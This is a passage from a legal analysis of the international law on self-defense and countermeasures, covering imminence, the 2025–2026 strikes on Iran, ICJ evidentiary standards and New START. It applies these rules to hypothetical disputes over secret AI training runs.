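The word "imminent" combines two judgments, one about whether an attack will come and one about when. Under the traditional test, as Deeks puts it, a state must be virtually certain that an attack will happen and virtually certain about its time, place and author. A government would not meet that test if it were nearly certain that its neighbour would invade in two years, or if it saw a one-in-five chance of a missile attack tonight.

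The two judgments are connected, because a state that waits usually gets more evidence. The legal scholar Matthew Waxman, whom Deeks quotes, argues that an adversary's real intentions are more likely to show as the attack gets closer, so a defender who waits makes fewer mistakes. Requiring the attack to be near is therefore partly a way of requiring better evidence.

The last-window reading gives up much of that protection. A state that strikes two years early has to predict what foreign leaders will decide, possibly before they have decided anything. Schmitt's original version required stronger proof of intent in return, since the attack had to be almost certain. Bethlehem's list doesn't clearly require this. It includes both the probability of an attack and the scale of the expected damage, so a state could argue that an enormous danger justifies force even if the odds are low. Weapons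 of mass destruction are the weapons whose use is hardest to predict, but Christopher Greenwood, a former ICJ judge, has argued that a state can treat an attack with them as imminent when it could not say the same of a conventional attack.

All of these views require a state to make some prediction. Even after an attack, a state may not use force merely as punishment, so it has to believe that more attacks are coming. But by then its adversary has at least shown that it is willing to attack.

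### Iran, June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders. The United States also struck the nuclear sites later that month. In its letter to the Security Council, Israel described an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes but did not mention Article 51, according to Just Security. The United States relied on collective self-defense, the right to help another state defend itself.

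Nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon. In March the US director of national intelligence had said that Iran was not building one, although its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. On June 12 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, had found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. The agency could not verify that Iran had kept its nuclear material out of weapons. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again on June 15.

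On these facts the strikes fail the strict reading of Article 51, and Schmitt agreed that they also fail the traditional test of imminence. He thought there was a respectable argument for them under the last-window test, but only if each condition was read generously. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and in his view a side that makes such threats should bear the risk of being taken literally. He would extend the capability condition to cover a weapon that Iran would probably have soon. And Israel might be unable to reach a finished bomb once it was underground. He also thought the opposite conclusion was reasonable, mainly because diplomacy may not have been exhausted.

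Each of these extensions has some merit, but together they replace a test that requires an almost certain attack with one that requires only a hostile state that may soon acquire a weapon. The new test would allow something close to the preventive force that Schmitt considers unlawful. Milanovic called the Israeli strikes "almost certainly illegal", according to Middle East Eye.

### Iran, from February 2026

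The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time the US government explained its legal position at greater length. In the *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the US ambassador told the Security Council that the United States was defending itself, Israel and its other allies in the region. He described the operation as the latest stage of an existing armed conflict and said that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures. He wrote that any assessment of imminence had to take account of Iran's conduct since 1979, when it took American diplomats hostage, but he did not identify an attack that Iran was about to launch.

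In April the State Department's legal adviser went further and wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". The department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) argues that the conflict had been under way since at least June 2025, and that a state already in a conflict need not show that each new attack is imminent. It also argues that the ceasefire after the June strikes did not end the conflict, because all sides kept preparing to fight.

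Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general, had already adopted this argument in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026). He quotes the law professors Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, who argue that attacks by Iran and the groups it supports had triggered the US right of self-defense, and that this right lasts until Iran is no longer willing or able to continue them.

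If this is correct, it largely stops mattering how soon an attack was expected or how sure the state was that it would come. Brian Finucane, who used to help draft such letters for the US government, rejects it in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). He argues that it confuses the rules on how to fight with the rules on when a state may start fighting. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's later attack lawful. The US defense secretary had also announced in June 2025 that the twelve-day war was over.

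Schmitt had taken a middle position the previous summer. He thought that Israel and Iran had long been at war. He also thought that a state need not justify each operation separately while fighting is more or less continuous, but that it does need a new justification for a major change after a lull. The February strikes came after about eight months of ceasefire and were far larger than the American strikes in June, so they seem to need a new justification even on his view.

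The State Department also argued in a footnote, as a fallback, that the last effective chance to stop an Iranian nuclear attack would come before Iran had the weapon. Dunlap defends a similar position in more detail. Before the June strikes, Iran had about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which it could have enriched to weapons grade within days. After the strikes, it expelled the inspectors, and the IAEA could no longer say for certain where the material was. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that within a year or 18 months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it.

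Milanovic answered that Iran had no nuclear weapon and that there was no proof its leaders would use one against either country. He said no attack was imminent, even on the broadest understanding of imminence. In a statement published by Just Security, *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), US-based specialists likewise found no evidence of an imminent threat that could support a claim of self-defense.

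It was also doubtful whether the strikes were necessary. Donald Trump had said that the June operation set Iran's programme back by years. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) points out that this makes it harder to argue that the February strikes were a last resort. Omani mediators reported that Iran had just agreed to important concessions, and more talks were due the following week. The US government replied that Iran had not negotiated in good faith. Oakley would not require a state to keep talking if the record shows no realistic prospect of success, and he does not think the date of the last meeting determines whether there was one.

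A deeper weakness in Rubio's argument is that, even if the chance to strike Iran with acceptable losses was closing, that is evidence about how urgent a strike was, not about whether Iran was going to attack. Almost any country that improves its defenses becomes harder to bomb, so if that were enough to justify striking first, a rival's rearmament would justify war. A government alarmed by another country's AI training could also say that its last chance to strike was passing, but it would first have to show that the training could lead to an armed attack.

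Oakley is more sympathetic to the closing-window argument. He thinks a state has in effect begun to commit itself to an attack if it has both the intent and the capability to use an arsenal that threatens another state's existence, provided competent intelligence supports that conclusion. On this view, the dispute over Iran is mainly about intent, which uranium stocks and missile counts cannot prove.

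Dunlap's remaining justification is protecting Iranians from their own government, rather than defending a state from attack. Iranian security forces had killed thousands of protesters that winter, and he suggests that this may have been a rare case in which outsiders could lawfully intervene. He acknowledges that most commentators considered NATO's comparable intervention in Kosovo in 1999 unlawful.

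### What other states accept

The reactions of other governments matter because customary law can change if enough states accept a new practice as lawful. In 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The United States said that a state's capacity to destroy its neighbour is not a sufficient reason to use force. But when Israel bombed a secret reactor at al-Kibar in Syria in 2007, hardly any government objected, although Syria was still some way from producing material for a bomb.

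Deeks thinks this silence might be a sign that states had become more tolerant of early strikes on nuclear programmes. She is cautious because one case cannot prove such a change and the facts in Syria differed from those in Iraq. Iraq had built its reactor openly and admitted inspectors, while Syria had hidden one that North Korea probably helped to build.

States were divided over the strikes on Iran. In June 2025 France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defense, according to Just Security, while several members of the Security Council called the strikes illegal. In March 2026 the Council condemned Iran's retaliation against the Gulf states and Jordan by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) reports that the resolution did not mention the American and Israeli bombing. But the United States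 can veto any resolution against itself, so the omission is weak evidence that the Council's members approved of the bombing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned the strikes. Spain and, at first, the United Kingdom restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in what they considered an illegal war.

Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen suggest that the mild Western response reflects dissatisfaction with the present law and that the law may have to change. A reply in Just Security, *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), treats the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and cites a consensus of experts. On the evidence so far, the reply makes the stronger case about current law. A government may keep quiet to protect an alliance or because it dislikes the target, without accepting a new legal right.

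The US legal justification for striking Iran also supports this. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ reasoned that a state tends to confirm a rule when it breaks the rule but claims that an exception applies. The US government argued mainly that a war was already under way, and made the case for striking before Iran had a bomb only in a footnote.

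## Who must prove a claim of self-defense, and how well?

A government that uses force in self-defense is at first the only judge of whether it was attacked. Few of these decisions reach a court. The ICJ has examined three claims of self-defense at length, two by the United States and one by Uganda, and rejected all three.

### How grave an attack must be

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. It said it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, and accused Nicaragua of arming rebels in El Salvador. Nicaragua sued the United States over these actions.

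In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the ICJ held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. A state commits an armed attack if it sends irregular fighters across a border to do roughly what an invading army would do. Minor border clashes and giving rebels weapons or supplies are not armed attacks, although both may be unlawful.

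The American claim failed mainly because of this threshold. The judges accepted that some weapons had reached the Salvadoran rebels through Nicaragua until early 1981. For the later period, they found too little evidence that the flow was large or that the Nicaraguan government was responsible for it. Better evidence would not have helped, because supplying weapons did not count as an armed attack.

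The United States had withdrawn from the case after the Court decided that it had jurisdiction, so the judges relied heavily on public material. They held that press reports cannot prove a fact but can corroborate other evidence. Many reports from a single source carry no more weight than that source. Officials' statements carry the most weight when they admit something damaging to their own government.

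Article 51 also requires a state to report its acts of self-defense to the Security Council immediately, which the United States had not done. An American reservation kept the Charter out of the case, so the Court applied customary law, which contains no such duty, and did not treat the omission as a separate breach. But it held that a missing report may be a sign that the state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defense (para. 200).

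### A missile and a mine

The United States did report its next disputed uses of force, during the Iran-Iraq War. Both countries were attacking ships in the Persian Gulf, and the US Navy was escorting Kuwaiti tankers that had switched to the American flag. On October 16, 1987, a missile hit one of these tankers, the *Sea Isle City*, near a Kuwaiti oil terminal and injured six crew members. Three days later, American warships attacked two Iranian oil platforms. On April 14, 1988, the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine, which injured ten sailors. Four days later, the United States attacked two more groups of platforms and several Iranian naval vessels.

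In *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003), Iran sued under a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries. Nobody denied that the United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms, so Iran did not need to prove it. But because the United States claimed self-defense, it had to prove that Iran had attacked first, and the ICJ found that the United States had not proved this.

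| American evidence | The Court's assessment |
|---|---|
| *Sea Isle City*: satellite and aerial images of missile sites on territory Iran had captured from Iraq | Too unclear to show that Iran had missile-firing equipment there |
| *Sea Isle City*: fragments of other missiles from the same year | Only suggestive, since nobody had recovered fragments of this missile |
| *Sea Isle City*: a Kuwaiti officer's account of the missile's path | Unreliable, because he gave it ten years later and saw neither the launch nor the impact |
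| *Sea Isle City*: a threat against the United States by Iran's president, three months earlier | Not proof that Iran carried out this attack |
| *Sea Isle City*: shipping and defense publications that blamed Iran | Secondary evidence from unknown sources |
| *Samuel B. Roberts*: mines found nearby, with serial numbers matching other Iranian mines | "Highly suggestive, but not conclusive" |
| *Samuel B. Roberts*: other signs of Iranian minelaying, including a captured ship with mines aboard | Not conclusive, because Iraq was laying mines too |

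Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile. The United States replied that Iraq had no launch site in the area and that American radar planes had detected no Iraqi military aircraft. The International Court of Justice did not decide which country was responsible. It held that the American claim would fail if the evidence did not show that Iran had fired the missile (para. 57).

The evidence about the mine was much stronger. The serial numbers connected Iran to the mines around the ship, but not directly to the one that exploded. For Iran to be innocent, someone else would have had to lay a mine in the same area as a group of Iranian mines. That was possible, because both sides in the war used mines, but Iran seems the more likely culprit. If the Court had asked only who probably laid the mine, the United States might well have won this point.

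The two incidents also differed in gravity. Even if Iran had fired the missile, the judges did not think this was an armed attack on the United States. They reasoned that someone firing from more than 100 kilometres away could not have aimed at that particular tanker, which was in Kuwaiti waters. The United States also cited earlier incidents, but the judges found that even together these did not amount to an armed attack. They accepted that mining a single warship might be enough to justify self-defense, so the doubt about who had laid the mine mattered more.

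### No discretion on necessity

The United States asked the judges to allow it some discretion if it had believed in good faith that the strikes were necessary for its security. The Court replied that the necessity requirement in self-defense is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for such discretion (para. 73).

The United States claimed that Iran used the platforms to track ships and launch attacks by helicopter and small boat, and it produced documents that its forces had seized during the first raid. The judges were not convinced. They also noted that the United States had often complained to Iran about mines, but they found no evidence that it had ever complained about the platforms. American forces had attacked one platform only as a "target of opportunity". A government that bombed a foreign data center without first protesting about it might have similar difficulty showing that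 the strike was necessary.

The judges considered the second set of strikes disproportionate as well. The wider operation destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft, in response to a mine that had damaged one ship and killed nobody.

Iran still lost the case, and the United States paid nothing. The treaty protected commerce between the two countries, and the judges found that the strikes had not interrupted any, because the first platforms were under repair and an American embargo on Iranian oil was in force by the time of the later strikes. The Court's American judge, Thomas Buergenthal, argued in *Separate Opinion of Judge Buergenthal* (2003) that his colleagues should not have ruled on self-defense once they had found no breach of the treaty, and he did not regard that ruling as authoritative.

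### Security interests are not enough

Two years later the Court was just as strict with Uganda. Ugandan troops had entered the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) with its consent to fight rebels who were raiding Uganda. The DRC withdrew its consent in August 1998, but the troops stayed and captured towns and airports hundreds of kilometres from the border.

Uganda claimed self-defense and accused the DRC of supporting the rebels. It relied on witness statements, media reports and other secondary accounts. The Court did not find this evidence weighty or convincing enough to hold the DRC responsible for the raids. It also observed that Uganda had not reported to the Security Council at the time.

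A document from Uganda's own military command further weakened the claim. It listed five reasons for the operation, and only one concerned past events. The others aimed to prevent future dangers, such as Sudan using Congolese territory to destabilise Uganda. The Court held that Article 51 does not permit force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond its strict limits, and that a worried government can turn to the Security Council instead (para. 148). A government that bombed an AI project to stop a rival from becoming more powerful would be defending this kind of interest.

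### The missing standard

None of the three judgments states how convincing the evidence has to be. In the oil platforms case, Buergenthal asked whether "sufficient" evidence had to be preponderant, convincing, overwhelming or beyond a reasonable doubt. He noted that the Court called the missile evidence insufficient but rejected the mine evidence because it was not "conclusive". He also thought the judges had examined each item separately, when several weak items might be persuasive together.

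Judge Higgins made a related complaint in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003). The judgment discusses the conflicting evidence about the missile in 15 paragraphs and the mine in only one, although she considered the mine evidence "rather weighty" and all of it pointed to Iran. She objected that nobody could tell how her colleagues had reached their conclusion, without saying that the conclusion was wrong.

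In *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, the legal scholar James Green proposes that the Court openly adopt a standard of "clear and convincing" evidence. A state claiming self-defense would have to show that an armed attack by the accused state was substantially more likely than not. Green thinks that a balance of probabilities is too weak a basis for starting a war, and that proof beyond a reasonable doubt is unrealistic for a government that has to defend itself quickly.

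Green believes that the Court was already moving towards this standard in the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms cases. He reads the DRC judgment as requiring convincing evidence of some attacks but apparently accepting a balance of probabilities for others. He admits that this reading is tentative, because he infers the standard from single words such as "convincing" and "suggest". The Court's word about the mine, "conclusive", sounds stricter than the standard he proposes.

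*Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) defends the Court's flexibility about the standard of proof as compatible with general principles of procedure. Green accepts flexibility for most disputes, because a trade violation and a genocide need different levels of proof. But he argues that every self-defense case raises the same question of whether a grave attack occurred and who was responsible. A government can hardly judge whether its evidence is good enough if it learns the standard only after it has used force.

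### When a state is honestly wrong

In July 1988, less than three months after the last strikes on the platforms, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's crew had mistaken the plane for a fighter. Iran sued, but the two countries settled in 1996, and the United States paid the victims' families without accepting legal responsibility.

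In January 2020 Iran made a similar mistake when it shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran has told the ICJ that the shooting was a human error made while its forces were on alert for an American attack (Babel, *UIA Flight PS752 Crash. Iran appeals court decision to consider case*). But the ICJ case is about whether the council of the UN's civil aviation agency may hear a complaint about the shooting (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026), so it may not settle whether such a mistake is a defense.

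RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) finds no consistent state practice on mistaken claims of self-defense. A court could excuse any honest mistake, excuse only a reasonable one, or hold the state responsible however careful it was.

Supporters of excusing reasonable mistakes point out that a government can act only on what it knows at the time. An enemy may deceive it, or a false radar reading may leave it minutes to decide. Buergenthal wanted the Court to consider the facts as the United States could reasonably have seen them before it struck. He thought it was reasonable to suspect Iran, which denied all attacks on neutral ships despite overwhelming evidence that it had carried out some. But he based his argument on the 1955 treaty, which allowed measures necessary to protect a party's "essential security interests", not on the general law of self-defense.

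The opposing argument relies first on the wording of Article 51, which requires an armed attack and not a reasonable belief in one. If a mistaken strike is lawful, the state it hits may have no right to defend itself and no claim to compensation, although it did nothing wrong. Excusing mistakes would also encourage governments to exaggerate the strength of their intelligence.

A possible compromise is to treat the strike as unlawful but blame the state less for it. Lawyers distinguish a justification, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, which leaves the act wrongful but protects the actor from some of the consequences. The victim of an excused strike could still defend itself. Vidmar sees a practical problem, because no international court has compulsory jurisdiction over all states to decide which deserve an excuse. Regojo Montero (2022), in a thesis on Flight PS752, suggests that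 a reasonable mistake could reduce the reparations a state owes.

The present law seems closer to requiring a real attack than to accepting a reasonable belief in one. In the oil platforms case, the Court asked whether the United States had proved an attack by Iran, not whether it had good reason to believe one had occurred. The case does not quite settle the matter, because the United States insisted it was right about Iran and never asked to be excused for a mistake. The general law on state responsibility is no clearer. Hernández Páez (2024), in *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law*, describes its "apparent silence" about the consequences of such mistakes.

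### Evidence a government will not show

A government with a valid claim of self-defense may be unable to prove it without exposing a spy or revealing what its satellites can see. The ICJ can hold hearings in private, but each side must still see the evidence the other gives the judges, including secret intelligence.

The Court did not hold Britain's secrecy against it in the Corfu Channel case, but a state that claims self-defense cannot expect much help from that decision. Such a state has to prove the attack, so it may lose if it withholds its best evidence. It could publish a summary, but judges who distrust press reports from unknown sources might also distrust an anonymous intelligence summary.

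Outside court, governments often claim that their secret evidence is strong, which is easy to do when nobody else can examine it. Green cites research by Mary Ellen O'Connell, who found that the United States had claimed "compelling" or "convincing" evidence for several strikes, including those on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. In Sudan, American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory. Officials said that a secretly collected soil sample contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Sudan denied making chemical weapons and asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request and the Council sent none.

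National oversight is only a partial substitute. In 2015 Britain killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State group, in a drone strike in Syria and said he was planning attacks in the United Kingdom. A parliamentary committee later saw the intelligence and agreed that Khan was a serious threat. But the government refused to show the committee the main document ministers had used to make their decision.

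### An attack that has not happened

The strike on Khan was partly meant to prevent future attacks, and the ICJ has never decided how a state must prove the danger of a future attack. In both the Nicaragua and DRC cases, it expressly left open whether a state may respond to an imminent attack. The American strikes on the oil platforms also responded to attacks that had supposedly already happened.

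A state can prove a past attack by using wreckage or serial numbers to show what happened and who did it, but to prove that an attack was coming, it would have to show what foreign leaders intended and were able to do. A successful first strike would also eliminate some of the evidence, because nobody could then observe whether the attack would have taken place.

This makes it harder to require that an attack be real. Judges could ask whether the other side had decided to attack, or only whether the defender had good reason to think so. Bethlehem's principles take the second approach, so a government that met them could be acting lawfully even if its enemy had never planned an attack.

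The choice of standard would matter most for unlikely but enormous dangers. If judges applied Green's proposal to a feared attack, a government would have to show that the attack was substantially more likely than not. A one-in-five chance of an attack that could kill millions would fall well short of that standard, but it might be enough under Bethlehem's principles.

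## May a state take countermeasures on suspicion?

A government that suspects a treaty violation but cannot point to an armed attack still has options short of force. It can withhold things it owes the other state, such as data, landing rights or access to money in its banks. Withholding them would normally be a violation too, but the law excuses it if it qualifies as a countermeasure.

The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, drew up. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law. The Articles let a state take countermeasures before any court has found a violation. But the violation must have happened, and a state that is wrong about it is liable for its countermeasures.

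A state needs to justify its response as a countermeasure only if the response breaks an obligation. A government can therefore stop selling AI chips to a country on suspicion alone, unless it has promised to supply them under an agreement.

### What a countermeasure may do

Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the violation, and only to make it comply. The state taking them temporarily suspends one or more of its own obligations and should, as far as possible, choose measures it can reverse. Article 53 requires it to end them once the responsible state has complied.

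A state that commits a violation must repair the harm as well as stop the violation, so it can't escape countermeasures by finishing the violation quickly. If a prohibited training run ended before anyone noticed it, other states could still use countermeasures to press the state to delete the model.

Article 50 rules out force, so a state can't bomb a data center as a countermeasure. It also protects fundamental human rights and the inviolability of embassies and diplomats. The state must still follow any procedure the two states have accepted for settling the dispute, because otherwise it could suspend the process that might show it was wrong.

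Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account how serious the violation is and which rights are at stake. The state may suspend an obligation on a different subject from the violation, although it will find suspending a closely related one easier to justify.

The response closest in kind to a prohibited training run would be another training run, but this would probably be unlawful under a treaty with many parties. As the International Law Commission explains, a countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the state that committed the original wrong. Every other party would still have a valid complaint about the second training run. The measure would also be hard to reverse, because the state could not unlearn what it had discovered by training the model.

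### Demand, notice and urgent measures

Under Article 52, the injured state normally begins by calling on the other state to stop the violation and repair the harm. It then gives notice that it has decided to take countermeasures and offers to negotiate. These steps can come close together, and after months of diplomacy a state will often have made the first demand already.

Notice gives the other state a chance to reply or reconsider, but it also gives that state time to prepare, for example by emptying its bank accounts before anyone freezes them. Article 52(2) therefore allows the injured state to take "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary" to preserve its rights, without prior notice or an offer to negotiate. The Commission's examples are temporary asset freezes and temporary stay orders.

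The exception for urgent countermeasures in Article 52(2) removes the duty to give notice and offer talks, but not the duty to make the initial demand. That demand may prompt a developer to move its chips or delete its logs. Urgency also does not lower the standard of proof or allow a state to act against a violation that has not happened. A government that fears another country will start a prohibited training run next month cannot use the exception to respond today, unless the other country has already done something that breaks the treaty.

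A state may not start countermeasures, and must suspend existing ones without undue delay, if the violation has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can make binding decisions. This is because the injured state can ask the judges for provisional measures instead. An arbitral tribunal counts only after the parties have formed it, and the Security Council does not count because it is a political body. If the other state ignores the tribunal's orders or otherwise fails to take part in good faith, the injured state may take countermeasures again.

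If training were still under way, the first condition would not be met, so a state could sue at the ICJ and keep its countermeasures in place.

### A change of planes in London

Much of this procedure comes from an arbitration between the United States and France over Pan Am flights to Paris. The American airline planned to fly there from the US West Coast, with passengers changing in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727. France refused permission, arguing that the two countries' 1946 air agreement did not allow a change of aircraft in a third country. Pan Am flew anyway, and on May 3, 1978, French police surrounded its plane at Orly airport and sent it back to London with the passengers still aboard, according to the award in *Air Services Agreement of 27 March 1946 case (United States/France)* (1978).

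The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day. On May 9 its aviation regulator ordered two French airlines to file their flight schedules, and on May 31 it ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris from July 12. The second order never took effect. On July 11 the two governments agreed to arbitrate and to let Pan Am operate a limited number of flights in the meantime.

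The tribunal decided by two votes to one that Pan Am was entitled to change planes in London, as long as it ran a continuous service. It also concluded unanimously that the United States had been entitled to act as it did, but the parties had agreed that this answer would be only advisory.

France had objected to one-sided measures while talks were still possible. The tribunal answered that, unless a treaty provides otherwise, "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States" (para. 81). A state that believes another has violated an obligation may assert its rights through countermeasures. It may do so even if it has a duty to negotiate, or if there is an arbitration clause but the tribunal cannot yet act. But the state must do everything it can to speed up the arbitration (para. 98), as the United States had done. Once the tribunal can order interim measures,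 the state loses the right to start countermeasures, at least to the extent that interim measures could serve the same purpose (para. 96).

The arbitrators knew that this freedom was risky and warned that countermeasures can provoke a further reaction, so a state should use them sparingly and count on its opponent's good sense rather than its weakness (para. 91 of the text published by the United Nations). They were also rather lenient about proportionality. They admitted that they lacked the evidence to measure it properly, but they gave weight to the principle in dispute as well as to the airlines' losses, and found the American response not clearly disproportionate. Paul Reuter, the arbitrator appointed by France, agreed with the result but had serious doubts on this point.

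Everyone knew that France had turned the plane back, and the disagreement was about what the 1946 agreement allowed. A government that suspects a hidden training run is in a weaker position, because it would first have to assess facts that only the other side can check.

### Who pays for a mistake

Under the International Law Commission's Articles, the standard is objective, so an honest belief in a violation is not enough. A state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril" and may be responsible for its own wrongful conduct if its assessment is wrong. The sentence about each state establishing its own legal situation could suggest otherwise, but the Commission rejects that reading. It notes that France had in fact broken the agreement, so the tribunal never decided whether an unjustified belief would have been sufficient.

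Countermeasures require an actual prior violation, regardless of how carefully the state investigated. Suppose a country freezes another's assets over a suspected training run, and inspectors later find a weather-forecasting center. The freeze was unlawful from the first day. The country that imposed it must release the assets and compensate the other for losses it can prove, even if the intelligence looked excellent at the time. A country that acts on a rumour and happens to be right has met the requirement of a prior violation.

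The main argument for this rule is that without it, an innocent state would suffer for another state's mistake. The same argument is made against excusing mistaken self-defense. The accusing state chose to act, and could have waited for better evidence or chosen a milder measure.

The risk of abuse is another reason to reject a defense of honest belief. Countermeasures are more useful to strong states than to weak ones, because a small country has few foreign-owned assets to freeze and little trade to cut off. The defense would add to this advantage, particularly if a strong state could keep its intelligence secret.

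But the rule works badly when the violator controls the evidence, because it gives more protection to states that are better at hiding violations. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that a rival is hiding a prohibited run. If it acts in five such cases, it can expect to be wrong once and to owe compensation, which may be acceptable given that it was right in the other four. It may also have to pay compensation in some of the cases where it was right. A state that relies on a countermeasure in court would probably have to prove the violation, just as the United States had to prove an Iranian attack in the oil platforms case. A rival that had violated the treaty but wiped its computers in time could then collect compensation.

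This is a real weakness, but a defense of honest belief seems a poor remedy, because innocent states would suffer for the concealment of guilty ones. Judges can reduce the problem by accepting indirect evidence when the accused state controls access to the site, as the ICJ did in the Corfu Channel case. The limits on countermeasures also reduce the harm a mistake can do. A state can return money it froze by mistake, but it can't bring back people it killed by bombing a laboratory. The objective rule is therefore easier to defend for countermeasures than for self-defense, where a government may have minutes to decide and its people may die if it waits.

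A government that suspects one violation can also respond to a different one that it can prove. If a treaty provides for inspections and the host refuses one, the refusal is a violation, whatever inspectors would have found. The United States had this kind of case against Russia in 2023.

### Withholding data under New START

New START was a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The two countries inspected each other's bases, exchanged databases twice a year and sent notifications when missiles or launchers moved. In August 2022 Russia refused an American inspection, and in February 2023 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. It promised to keep to the treaty's limits but stopped providing the databases and notifications.

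The United States called the suspension invalid and responded in stages, as set out in the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). After confirming that Russia would not send its database in March, the United States withheld its own. From June 1 it also stopped most notifications, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and withheld telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight.

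These measures followed the Articles closely. The United States gave Russia advance notice and offered to reverse them if Russia complied. It withheld the same kinds of information that Russia was withholding, which made proportionality easy to argue, and it stayed within the treaty's weapons limits. It also kept sending notices of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, so the measures did not add to the risk that a test launch would be mistaken for an attack. The telemetry measure may not have needed a legal excuse, since the State Department noted that the treaty did not require the United States to provide telemetry unilaterally.

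Russia had announced what it was doing, so nobody had to infer its violation from satellite images. The two governments agreed that the inspections and data had stopped but disagreed about whether this was justified. The United States later suspected another violation but could not confirm it, partly because Russia had stopped sending the data. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia might have exceeded the limit on deployed warheads by a small number during 2024. The US State Department (2025) said that it could not certify Russian compliance.

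The countermeasures did not bring Russia back to New START. When the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing its limits informally (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead. In late September, the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

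The treaty was due to expire anyway, and nothing here shows that the countermeasures ended it. Withholding American data put some pressure on Russia but gave the United States no information about Russian warheads, which shows the limits of responding to secrecy in kind. If one party to an AI treaty barred a rival's inspectors because the rival had barred its inspectors, both sides would know less about each other's training runs. Withholding chips or money might work better, but such measures would be harder to compare with the violation and so harder to defend as proportionate.

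### States that are not directly injured

Article 49 refers to an "injured" state, and it is not obvious which state a secret training run injures. Article 48 lets other states demand that a violator stop and provide reparation for the victims if the obligation protects a collective interest of a group they belong to or is owed to the international community as a whole. The Gambia relied on a similar shared interest when it sued Myanmar over the Rohingya.

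The law is unsettled on whether such states may also take countermeasures. The International Law Commission reviewed several cases in which states had tried. The United States banned trade with Uganda in 1978 over what Congress called genocide, and it suspended South African Airways' landing rights in 1986 because of apartheid. In 1998 Britain stopped Yugoslav flights over the crisis in Kosovo. It had first planned to give the year's notice that its aviation agreement required, then decided that President Slobodan Milosevic's government had forfeited its right to that notice because of his human rights record.

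The Commission considered this practice too sparse, and limited to too few states, to establish a right. Article 54 therefore says only that the Articles do not affect the right of these states to take "lawful measures", and leaves open whether those include countermeasures. Practice has grown since then. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, although Russia had not attacked them. Many lawyers defend the freeze as a countermeasure, but the governments have said little about its legal basis.

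Supporters of third-party countermeasures argue that without them, a violation of a shared rule may go unanswered because the direct victim is too weak to respond or because there is no single victim. Opponents fear that many states would punish the same violation at once, each on its own reading of the facts. Their combined measures might be far out of proportion to the violation even if each one was modest.

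Parties to an AI treaty might avoid this dispute. Under Article 42, a breach injures every other party if it radically changes the position of them all with respect to further performance, and the Commission gives disarmament treaties as an example. If each party holds back from training only because the others do, one secret training run arguably injures them all. A state outside the treaty would find it harder to claim an injury.

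### Must a state show its evidence?

Article 52 requires a state to demand compliance and usually to give notice before taking countermeasures, but it does not mention evidence. The Commission wants the accused state to have some chance to respond, which is hard if it doesn't know why it is suspected. But publishing the evidence could expose intelligence sources.

Governments have discussed this problem mostly in connection with cyber operations, where the attacker is often unknown and the proof often secret. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before responding. Jeremy Wright took the same view for Britain in 2018. Germany agreed in 2021 that there is no general duty to publish detailed evidence. But UN expert groups that included Russia and China agreed in 2015 and again in 2021 that accusations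 against states "should be substantiated". The groups made this a recommendation, and they did not say that the evidence must be public.

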